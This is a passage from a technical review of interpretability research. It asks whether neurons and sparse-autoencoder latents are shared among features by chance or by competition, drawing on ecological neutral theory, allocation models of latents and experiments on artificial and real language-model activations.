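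Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was fairly close to the formula's prediction of 64 for the narrowest network and 4 for the widest. Doubling the number of neurons only halves the expected number of polysemantic ones, which falls below one only above 16,384 neurons. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a result of similar scale for sparse autoencoders. With at least $n^2$ random neurons, each of $n$ features almost certainly starts with a separate neuron that responds strongly to it and only weakly to the others.

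### Conditions for incidental sharing

Features can share a unit in this network without hurting performance because no two features ever occur together in training. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect.

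Two features that already share a neuron might keep sharing it even if they sometimes occur together, though this is an inference from the form of the network and not a published result. To separate from its partner, a feature first has to gain a small weight $\varepsilon$ on an unused neuron. This raises the penalty in proportion to $\varepsilon$ but improves the reconstruction only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Gradient descent would therefore not start to separate the features, even if full separation would lower the loss. Co-occurrence would have to separate them earlier, while each is still spread over several neurons.

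The penalty on activity is a larger limitation, because few modern networks use one. Without it, nothing in this network makes features line up with neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper on the same idea, adds noise in the neurons as a second cause. Lecomte and colleagues left open whether nonlinear activation functions, which most networks have, produce the same winner-take-all process.

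### Neutral theory and priority effects

Under ecology's neutral theory, a species can become common or rare through chance alone, a process ecologists call drift. When a tree dies in a hypothetical forest of 100 trees, a seedling from a randomly chosen survivor replaces it. A species with 60 of the trees has a 60% chance of eventually taking over the forest, although its trees are no better than the others.

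Chance can also matter when neither of two species can invade the other. The first to arrive may then keep out even a better competitor. Ecologists call this a priority effect.

Incidental polysemanticity partly resembles both. All neurons are equally suited to every feature, as in neutral theory. But in the equation above, only the initial weights are random and training is deterministic after that, so the process is closer to a priority effect than to drift. The penalty turns a small lead into complete dominance because it subtracts the same amount from every weight, much as a fixed hunting quota harms a small herd more than a large one.

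Niche and neutral explanations can both hold in one community. *Minimal model of self-organized clusters with phase transitions in ecological communities* (Li, Kardar and colleagues, 2026) places species in a ring, all with the same carrying capacity, and each competes equally strongly with its $K$ nearest neighbours on either side. With six species, $K=1$ and a competition coefficient above 1, the survivors can be species 1, 3 and 5, species 2, 4 and 6, or any two species on opposite sides of the ring, which makes five possible outcomes. Niche overlap prevents neighbours from surviving together, and the starting populations determine which of the five outcomes occurs. The outcomes with two survivors support a smaller total population than those with three, but they persist because no missing species can invade.

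When $K$ is larger and the coefficient is somewhat below 1, groups of similar species survive together, with gaps between the groups. Here neutral theory explains why similar species coexist within a group, and niche theory explains the gaps. If competition is weak enough, all species survive and the starting populations no longer matter.

For features, this suggests that interference could limit which arrangements are stable, while the initial weights determine which of them forms. Chance and competition would then be parts of one explanation, and chance would matter most where competition is strong.

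### What happens when neurons are plentiful

If features share neurons only because neurons are scarce, sharing should stop once there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If chance causes the sharing, it should continue past that point and decline slowly, in proportion to $1/m$.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) increased the number of neurons while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. They trained networks to classify inputs by whether they satisfied at least one of several clauses, each requiring four particular variables to be true. A network with eight neurons for eight clauses was 78.7% accurate. Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two, each with half of the original neuron's inputs, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each clause together, and to 88.7% when they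 divided the inputs at random. Splitting generally helped most when there were many clauses per neuron.

Kong and colleagues interpret this as relief from scarcity. However, one neuron can detect one clause, so the original network's eight neurons were already enough in principle, yet it had learned a clear pattern of weights for only some of the clauses. The chance view would predict this, and on that view extra neurons should also reduce accidental sharing. Lecomte and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy, in which a polysemantic neuron is duplicated, a little noise is added to the copies and they are trained further. Separating the two explanations would require counting the shared neurons in networks with many more neurons than clauses.

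Two other experiments used far more neurons than features. He and colleagues' modular addition network had 512 neurons for 11 frequencies. Chance determined which frequency each neuron kept, but no neuron ended up with two. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied inputs that fall into clusters, each with its own rule for the correct output. They prove that, with very small initial weights, each neuron turns towards a single cluster early in training, and that its initial direction alone determines which one. Directions that mix clusters are unstable. An unlucky initialization can therefore leave a cluster without a neuron, but it doesn't put two clusters on one neuron. By their formula, 196 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability.

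The difference seems to arise because neurons compete for each feature in the network of Lecomte and colleagues, whereas features or clusters compete for each neuron in the other two. In the first network, each feature keeps one neuron, but a neuron can win two features. In the others, each neuron keeps only one feature or cluster, though many neurons can keep the same one. Whether chance leads features to share a neuron would then depend on which kind of competition training creates. None of these studies includes this comparison, and nobody appears to have established which kind is more common in language models.

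Neither scarcity nor accidental collisions can explain the unspecialized neurons in the fully trained networks of Abedsoltan and colleagues. With 4,096 neurons for 25 clusters, only 16% of the active neurons specialized in a single cluster when the network used ReLU, compared with 78% when it used GELU, a smoother activation function. The ReLU network still had more specialists, about 610 compared with 335, but it also kept thousands of other neurons active. Neurons were not scarce, since there were 164 per cluster, and the formula $n^2/4m$ gives only 0.04 neurons shared by accident. The proof covers only early training from very small weights, so it does not show what happened later.

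How researchers set the initial weights also affects specialization. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed a linear network with two hidden neurons. A neuron learns faster if its output weight starts much larger than its input weights, and if this advantage is large enough, it learns the whole task before the other neuron begins. They also trained autoencoders to represent the separate factors behind their data. Larger initial weights made the units less specialized, while the reconstruction error stayed about the same. The degree of specialization therefore depended on the scale of the initial weights, which researchers choose, rather than on the loss or luck.

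### Whether the same features share a neuron in every training run

The chance view also predicts that different features will share neurons if training starts from a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights. Finding such changes would not be enough to confirm it, because scarcity also leaves the choice open when features are interchangeable. Finding the same pairs again would be much more informative. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, any given pair shares a neuron with probability 1/2,000. The expected number of pairs that share a neuron in both of two networks is therefore

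$$4{,}950\times\left(\frac{1}{2{,}000}\right)^2\approx 0.001.$$

Even one repeated pair would be strong evidence that the two features share a neuron for some reason other than chance, such as how rarely they occur together.

No published experiment appears to have made this test on neurons. The closest is a comparison of whole neurons by Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, who examined five copies of GPT-2 Small trained from different seeds. They called a neuron universal if its activity matched that of some neuron in another copy much better than it matched anything in a randomly rotated layer. Only 5.7% of neurons qualified late in training, and between 2.4% and 11.3% did under stricter and looser thresholds. (Sparse autoencoders also depend on the seed: in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), two that differed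 only in their seed shared 30% of their latents on Llama 3 8B.)

Most neurons in GPT-2 Small have no close counterpart in another copy, as the chance view predicts. But a neuron can lack a counterpart for other reasons, such as another copy spreading the same feature over several neurons. Chance also seems to matter least for the neurons that most affect the model's predictions, since switching off the universal neurons, which do have counterparts, changed those predictions far more than switching off the others.

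To look for repeated pairs in a language model, researchers first need a reliable way to recognize a shared neuron. A neuron that fires for the word "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may seem to represent two features when it only detects the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that most GPT-2 neurons that standard measures flag as polysemantic are word detectors like this. They would produce the same apparent pairs in every training run, which could be mistaken for evidence against the chance view.

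Even when a neuron is clearly shared, Lecomte and colleagues leave open whether researchers can distinguish incidental sharing from necessary sharing using the trained weights alone, or also need a record of training.

### Counting a head start as fitness

A supporter of the competition view can reply that a lucky start is one component of fitness. Ding and colleagues, for example, used a circle's initial signal to predict whether it would survive. Researchers can measure this signal before they know the outcome, so the reply is not circular. The approach can also give exact predictions. He and colleagues prove that when all frequencies in a neuron start at the same strength, the frequency whose input and output waves start out closest to alignment wins.

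The drawback, again an inference, is that this kind of fitness depends on the initial weights and not on the feature. The same feature can be the fittest under one seed and the least fit under the next, so its frequency and importance no longer determine whether it gets its own unit. Across seeds, the theory can predict only rates, such as the $n^2/4m$ neurons that will each be shared by two features. To predict the outcome of a single run, researchers need the initial weights and a list of the competing features. They can write that list before training starts for modular addition, but not for a language model.

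## The view that sparse autoencoder statistics reflect the autoencoder's own allocation problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to divide a limited number of latents among features, just as a network does with its capacity. If a rare feature has no latent, it may be because the model never represented the feature, or because the model represents it well but the SAE left it out.

### The model's allocation and the SAE's

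Training a language model divides dimensions and neurons among features to improve next-token prediction, while training an SAE divides latents among features to reduce reconstruction error and latent activity. Standard SAE training doesn't account for what later layers do with the activations. *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes "features of the model", which the model's computations use, from "features of the activations", which describe statistical patterns in the activations.

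Suppose a model represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. The model's features are then blue, red, square and circle, and every object has two of them. An SAE with four latents could learn these features, but it could also learn one latent for each of the four combinations. The sparsity penalty favours the combinations because only one latent is then active at a time. The SAE would then contain a specialist for blue squares, although the model represents them with two more general features.

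The number of latents can mislead in the same way. In another of the post's examples, activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions. The model treats the curve as 100 directions, while an SAE covers it with 500 latents, each active on a short segment. In the comments on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, the authors agree that such examples are not conclusive. The examples show that the model's and the SAE's allocations can differ, but they don't show how often this happens.

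Training a wider SAE on the same model provides a partial check. The model has not changed, so if a feature appears only in the wider SAE, the narrower one must have left it out. If a feature is missing at every width, the cause remains unclear.

### Dividing latents among features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as the problem of dividing a budget of latents. They assume that each activation vector is the sum of a few features, each confined to its own subspace, and that these subspaces are perpendicular. They also assume that each latent responds to only one feature and has a decoder direction within that feature's subspace. The loss on a whole vector is then the sum of the losses on its features. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on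 it when it has $n_i$ latents, the best SAE minimizes

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features are not perpendicular and that absorption violates the assumption of one feature per latent. Perpendicular subspaces cannot outnumber the dimensions of the network's activation space, so the assumptions exclude superposition. Features in their model compete only for latents and never interfere with one another.

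In the simplest case, every feature is discrete, meaning it is either absent or present at strength 1. The loss on a feature is 1 if it has no latent and $\lambda$, the sparsity penalty, if it has one. Giving the same feature more latents does not reduce its loss further. The best SAE with $N$ latents therefore gives one to each of the $N$ most frequent features. If frequency falls with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the part of the loss that more latents can remove falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.

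A strict frequency cutoff can therefore appear in an SAE's latents even if the model represents every feature equally well, so such a cutoff is not evidence that rare features lost a competition inside the model.

### Features that can use many latents

Some features cannot be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-dimensional feature as irreducible if it cannot be split into lower-dimensional features that are independent or never occur together. The days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, are a common example. A feature manifold is a feature that takes a continuous range of values in several dimensions, such as a position on a circle.

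When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a single circle, extra latents "tiled" it, each firing on a smaller arc. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents, although four are enough to reconstruct every point.

The sparsity penalty explains why the extra latents help. If $n$ latents are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, exactly reconstructing a point halfway between two neighboring latents requires their activations to add up to $1/\cos(180^\circ/n)$. This is 1.41 with four latents, 1.08 with eight and 1.01 with 24. A latent pointing at the point would need an activation of only 1, so tiling the circle with more latents lowers the penalty without improving the reconstruction.

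### When common manifolds take most of the latents

To see how such features affect the rest, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on every feature fall as $L(n)=n^{-\beta}$. As in the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best division gives every feature the same marginal benefit, so $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ must be equal for all features that have latents. This gives

$$n_i\propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}.$$

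A feature counts as found if this formula gives it at least about one latent. There are two regimes:

- If $\alpha<\beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues call this regime benign.
- If $\beta<\alpha$, the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$. In this "pathological" regime, the share of latents that find a new feature approaches zero as the SAE grows.

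If $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.05$, the number of features found grows as $N^{0.62}$, so a tenfold increase in latents yields only about a fourfold increase in features found. By the same formulas, an SAE with a million latents would find about 3,000 features and use about 45% of its latents on the most frequent one.

Latents pile up on a manifold, even though each extra one helps so little, because the benefit of finding new features shrinks even faster. At $\beta=0.05$, halving the loss on a manifold takes about a million times more latents. Suppose the most frequent feature is a manifold and all the others are discrete. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and measure benefits relative to the manifold's frequency, the $n$th latent on the manifold lowers the loss by about $0.05/n^{1.05}$, while finding the discrete feature of rank $n$ lowers it by about $1/n^{1.7}$. The discrete feature is worth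 over four times as much as the extra latent at $n=10$, but less than a quarter as much at $n=1{,}000$.

Michaud and colleagues simulated this mixture of one manifold and many discrete features, with $\alpha=0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and almost all the other latents went to the manifold. Most of these latents would look like narrow specialists, but they would all represent parts of one common feature.

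### The same formula for networks

The allocation formula comes from Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which used it to describe how neural networks, not SAEs, divide their capacity. Brill pictures possible inputs as points on a grid and links neighbouring points if the same function gives the right output for both. If the links are random and at a critical density, the linked points form clusters whose sizes follow a power law, which is a standard result of percolation theory.

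Each cluster acts as a subtask, and larger clusters matter more because more inputs belong to them. The network has $N$ units of capacity to divide among the clusters. Its error on a cluster that gets $n$ units falls as $n^{-c/D}$, where $D$ is the cluster's dimension and $c$ depends on the kind of network. The best division gives the $k$th largest cluster capacity in proportion to $k^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+c/D)}$, and gives none to clusters beyond a cutoff rank. This is the formula of Michaud and colleagues with $c/D$ in place of $\beta$. For high-dimensional data and a network with ReLU activations, Brill derives $\alpha=1$ and $c/D=1$, which puts the network on the boundary between the two regimes.

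The same formula describes a network dividing capacity among subtasks and an SAE dividing latents among features, so the two could produce similar patterns. A bias towards frequent features in an SAE's latents could come from either process or both, so finding this bias does not confirm a theory about the network.

### Which regime real SAEs are in

Michaud and colleagues could not determine whether real SAEs are in the pathological regime, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or the shapes of most manifolds. To estimate $\alpha$, they took two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, and ranked each SAE's latents by how often they fired. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, firing frequency fell with a slope of $-0.74$ on logarithmic axes in the SAE with about 16,000 latents, and $-0.57$ in the one with about 32,000.

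They conclude that $\alpha$ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. This appears to be a mistake, because their formula makes the slope $-(1+\alpha)$, so the two measurements give $\alpha=-0.26$ and $\alpha=-0.43$. A negative $\alpha$ is below any positive $\beta$, so at face value the slopes favour the benign regime. But slopes this shallow cannot continue to ever rarer features, because the sum of all feature frequencies, which equals the average number of features present on an input, would grow without limit.

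Latent frequencies also don't reliably indicate feature frequencies, because tiling flattens the curve. If $n_i$ latents tile feature $i$, each fires roughly in proportion to $p_i/n_i$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\beta=0.05$ for every feature, the latents' firing rates would differ by less than a factor of two across the 3,000 features that a million latents would find. The measured slopes correspond to factors of about 14 and 30 between ranks 100 and 10,000. Differences this large seem to rule out an SAE that tiles every feature, but not one that tiles a few common ones.

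Michaud and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, estimating $\alpha$ from the exponents that describe how language models improve with size, which earlier studies put at 0.07 and 0.34. With $\beta=0.05$, both values fall in the pathological regime, but the effect would be milder. An autoencoder with ten times as many latents would capture about 9.6 times as many features at $\alpha=0.07$ and about six times as many at $\alpha=0.34$.

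The value of $\beta=0.05$ comes from SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, where every point is the same distance from the centre. For some of these spheres, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would for a feature that varies in strength, the loss levelled off much sooner. A feature with $d$ dimensions then needed about $2d$ latents, one for each direction along each axis, or about 12 for a six-dimensional feature. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic, and call this result probably the strongest argument against pathological scaling.

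### Why varying intensity may stop the tiling

The levelling off may be due to the SAE's encoder rather than its loss. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, analyses an ideal SAE that can choose the best activations for each input and doesn't have to compute them in one pass. If two latents are active on an input, a single latent pointing in the input's direction could reconstruct it equally well with less total activity. Given enough latents, an ideal SAE therefore keeps splitting features until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. Points in the same direction can share a latent whatever their distance from the centre, so varying intensity would not stop an ideal SAE from splitting a sphere into thousands of pieces.

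A one-pass encoder has more difficulty because each latent fires only when its match exceeds a fixed threshold, so the width of the segment it covers changes with intensity. If the threshold is 0.9, a latent fires on points within 26 degrees of its direction at distance 1, within 63 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the experiments, which used ReLU encoders and a variant called JumpReLU, both with thresholds of this kind. A TopK encoder, which keeps only the best-matching latents, depends more on how matches rank than on their size. It might continue tiling where the others stop, so the hopeful result for varying intensity may not apply to every kind of SAE.

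### Evidence from 2026

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel, McGrath and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represent the manifolds of concepts such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week.

They distinguish three possible outcomes. In capture, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole manifold, as in the $2d$ solution. In shattering, each latent covers a separate piece. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap and no small group is sufficient. To tell these apart, they reconstructed each manifold from a growing number of latents. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied, which indicates dilution. On the manifold of years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last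 digit and others that carried information about the decade.

Real manifolds therefore take more latents than the compact solution would need. But Bhalla and colleagues did not measure how that number grows as SAEs get wider, or whether it grows at the expense of rarer features. An SAE could use 50 latents to represent years at every width without entering the pathological regime.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the growth. They analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models and calculated how quickly each layer's reconstruction error falls as SAEs get wider. In the larger model, a measure of how sharply the activations curve accounted for 93% of the variation in this rate between layers. It also predicted the rate for blocks of layers left out of the fit, which layer depth alone did not.

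In the model of Michaud and colleagues, feature frequencies set the rate in the benign regime, while the shape of the manifolds sets it in the pathological one. A strong link with curvature may therefore indicate the pathological regime, but this evidence is indirect, and Zaher and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They attribute the link largely to the error left when sparse combinations of straight directions approximate curved surfaces, which falls only slowly as latents are added. Most layers also had SAEs of only two widths, and the wider ones had different training budgets.

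Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of dimension and curvature by training SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds. The number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell as the SAE got wider, and curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The effect of dimension agrees with Brill's exponent $c/D$, which is smaller for manifolds with more dimensions.

### Missing and merged features without manifolds

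An SAE can also leave features out even when it has enough latents and there are no manifolds. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents as features. When feature frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance.

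The allocation model for discrete features predicts that all 3,200 would get a latent. It fails here, probably because it assumes perpendicular features and perfect training. With equally frequent features, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered only three features. An SAE's preference for common features can therefore be much stronger than its number of latents requires, and it depends on the type of SAE. In another test on artificial data, *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found that recovery of feature combinations improved sharply when there were about as many latents as features. Every feature in that test was present on 20% of inputs, so none were rare.

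The loss also determines whether a latent is general or specific. Dorrell shows that an ideal SAE never has a latent that is active only when another one is. For example, it could not have both a latent for all dogs and one for labradors. If the dog and labrador directions are perpendicular and have length 1, representing a labrador takes a total activity of 2 with two latents, but only 1.41 with one latent pointing at the sum. The SAE therefore either splits "dog" into breeds or keeps a dog latent that is inactive for labradors, which is called absorption.

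Dorrell tested this rule on 3,700 of the more active latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no pair that violated it. Dorrell did find violations when running the same SAE on other layers, on code, or on French and German text. The lack of overlap between general and specific latents therefore seems to come from fitting the SAE to its training data, and does not show that the model itself lacks a general feature for dogs.

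The strength of the sparsity penalty affects how many features an SAE appears to find. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) trained SAEs of increasing width on a network with 64 hidden neurons that had learned a simple logical task. With an adequate penalty, the number of features levelled off as the SAEs grew wider. With a weak penalty, the number kept growing because the SAEs split single features into finer parts. A very strong penalty suppressed features altogether.

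### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

If specialized latents show how training divided a model's capacity, an untrained model should have none. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on versions with random weights. Some of these versions kept the trained model's token embeddings, while others randomized them too. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

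They scored 100 latents from each SAE automatically. A language model wrote an explanation of what activates each latent, then used that explanation to judge whether marked tokens in new text activated it. In many settings, scores for the random models were close to those for the trained model, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction quality were also similar. The gap in explanation scores between random and trained models narrowed as models grew.

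Heap and colleagues found that the latents of trained and random models differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers represent more abstract features. In random models it stayed low, so many latents responded to only one or a few tokens.

Random weights can produce this result because they preserve much of the structure of the input. If the embeddings are sparse sums of feature directions, $\mathbf{x}=D\mathbf{z}$, multiplying them by a random matrix $W$ gives $W\mathbf{x}=(WD)\mathbf{z}$, which has the same sparse features in new directions. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random MLP could even make its inputs look sparser. An SAE can therefore find specialists that reflect the statistics of the text rather than competition during the network's training.

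In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several replies blamed the scoring method rather than SAEs. A latent that fires on one token is the easiest kind to explain, so random models can score well without any complex features. In a 2023 test quoted in the thread, Anthropic researchers found many single-token features in a one-layer model with random weights, but could not make sense of most of the others. Heap and colleagues likewise state that their results do not mean SAEs fail to find learned features in trained models. They mention an earlier study of chess-playing transformers in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

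Korznikov and colleagues ran a complementary test on trained models, keeping parts of the SAE random. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Across the restricted versions, interpretability was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and the score for editing the model's knowledge was 0.73, compared with 0.72. The 0.8 limit still leaves the SAE room to learn a good deal, because a direction that satisfies it can have a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to its starting point. But versions with completely fixed decoder directions also remained competitive.

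For theories of competition, the most useful test would compare trained and random models on the frequencies of features with and without latents, and on the shares of dead and dense latents. Heap and colleagues' main results cover explanation scores, reconstruction and the spread over tokens, but not these statistics. If features needed the same minimum frequency to get a latent in both models, that cutoff would reflect the text and the SAE. Only a difference between the two models could be evidence of how the trained model itself divides its capacity.

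## Does a feature's frequency predict whether it gets its own unit?

There is a rough minimum frequency below which a feature doesn't get its own latent. The evidence comes from three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### Concept frequency and the size of the SAE

Templeton and colleagues checked whether a concept had its own latent by giving the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and taking the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a human rater decided whether the concept, or some part of it, was the most important thing in any of the explanations. An explanation that listed Feynman as one example of a mid-20th-century physicist would fail, but one with the phrase "especially Richard Feynman" would barely pass.

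They applied this test to chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a latent was similar in all four categories and lower for larger SAEs.

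In each SAE, this threshold was slightly below one mention per N tokens, where N is the number of living latents (about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million in the three SAEs). The chance that a concept had a latent rose smoothly with the logarithm of its frequency, and the threshold marks the middle of that rise. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of living latents, the curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with about a billion living latents.

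The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues can account for this relation in two ways. In its benign regime, the threshold for an SAE with $N$ latents falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$, where $\alpha$ sets how steeply frequency falls with rank. In its pathological regime, the threshold falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$, where $\beta$ sets how quickly extra latents lower the loss on a manifold. A threshold close to $1/N$ therefore suggests that the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is close to zero, but does not show which of them is smaller. The constraint is also loose, because over the elevenfold range between the smallest and largest SAE, an exponent of 1.3 instead of 1 would lower the threshold by only a further factor of two.

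### The London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents in their largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs. They concluded that the model has many more features than they had found.

The missing boroughs are good evidence that the SAE's latents do not capture all the information in the model, but weaker evidence that the model has a separate feature for each borough. Templeton and colleagues point out that two general latents, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state, would together identify New York City. The model may represent some boroughs through similar combinations.

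In the larger SAEs, some of the extra latents divided some common concepts more finely, and others represented new concepts. San Francisco had one latent in the smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. Latents for new subjects, such as earthquakes, had no nearby counterpart in the smallest SAE.

The measurement has some weaknesses. A search for "lead" also finds the verb, which makes the element look more common than it is. A larger SAE also has more chances to contain a latent that fits a concept by accident. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) studied SAEs trained on a model's representations of bird photographs. Scores for how well latents matched labelled concepts rose steadily with the number of latents, even when the SAE was untrained. The paper also attributes the lack of a latent for purple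 underparts to how few photographs show them, though this is a single example.

The most serious problem is that the SAEs were trained on text very similar to the model's training text. A concept that is rare in one is rare in the other, so if a rare concept is missing, the results cannot show whether the model or the SAE failed to learn it.

### Recovery of known features

Artificial data removes this ambiguity because researchers put the features in themselves. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs that had as many latents as the data had features. The features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. A threshold of one over the number of latents would be one in 3,200, and about 54% of the features were more common than that. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, which is fairly close to that share, but the other three types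 recovered only 7% to 9%.

None of the four SAE types recovered any of the rarest features. If each SAE had recovered exactly the most common features, the cutoff would have been about one input in 1,100 for TopK and one in 30 to 40 for the others, a difference of about 30 times. Matryoshka, one of the weaker types, recovered slightly more features of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

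An SAE might miss a rare feature because its training data contains too few examples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) largely avoid this problem in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many of the features form hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever. The most common feature is present on 40% of inputs and the rarest on one in 2,000. Each SAE trained on 200 million inputs, so even the rarest feature occurred about 100,000 times.

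The SAEs had 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using F1, which is 1 only if there are no false alarms or misses. The best type of SAE averaged about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contained almost all the information needed to detect the common features, but the SAEs failed to isolate some of it. With too few latents, training can lower the reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent, which makes it less clear which features have their own latent.

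These scores are averages over latents, so they don't show how recovery depends on frequency. A follow-up paper, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), assumes that an SAE with 4,096 latents learns roughly the 4,096 most common features, but does not test this. Across 35 SAEs, the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features ranged from only 0.56 to 0.79. Yet a classifier using up to 16 latents detected single features from the common group with over 99% accuracy in almost every SAE. As in the New York City example, several latents can together identify a feature that none of them represents cleanly.

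### Changing only how uneven the frequencies are

In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) varied the spread of feature frequencies directly. They generated a million artificial activations in 768 dimensions, with about 60 features active at a time, and made the frequency of the $i$th-ranked feature proportional to $i^{-s}$. At $s=0$ all features are equally common, and at $s=1$ the most common are far more frequent than the rest. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the true features and their matched latents. Unrelated directions would score about 0.15.

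| Type of SAE | 3,072 features, $s=0$ | 3,072 features, $s=1$ | 12,288 features, $s=0$ | 12,288 features, $s=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| TopK | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| ConSDL | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

With 3,072 features, uneven frequencies made recovery worse for every type. If each feature were either perfectly recovered or completely missed, the scores at $s=1$ would mean that ReLU missed about 79% of the features, TopK 29% and ConSDL 7%. The missed features are presumably the rare ones, but Choi and colleagues report only averages, so we can't confirm this from the scores.

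With 12,288 features, uneven frequencies helped TopK, probably because a skewed distribution contains at least some features common enough to learn. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered almost none of them. But frequency is only one influence on recovery. Korznikov and colleagues found that TopK recovered 99.9% of equally common features in a set-up with fewer dimensions and fewer active features. Choi and colleagues suggest that such differences in set-up may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover features.

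Choi and colleagues propose ConSDL, which replaces the one-pass encoder with sparse coding, the problem that the Lotka-Volterra equations solve for a single input. Its latents therefore actually compete during training. Its high scores show that the rare features in this data were learnable and that the other SAEs missed them because of how they were trained.

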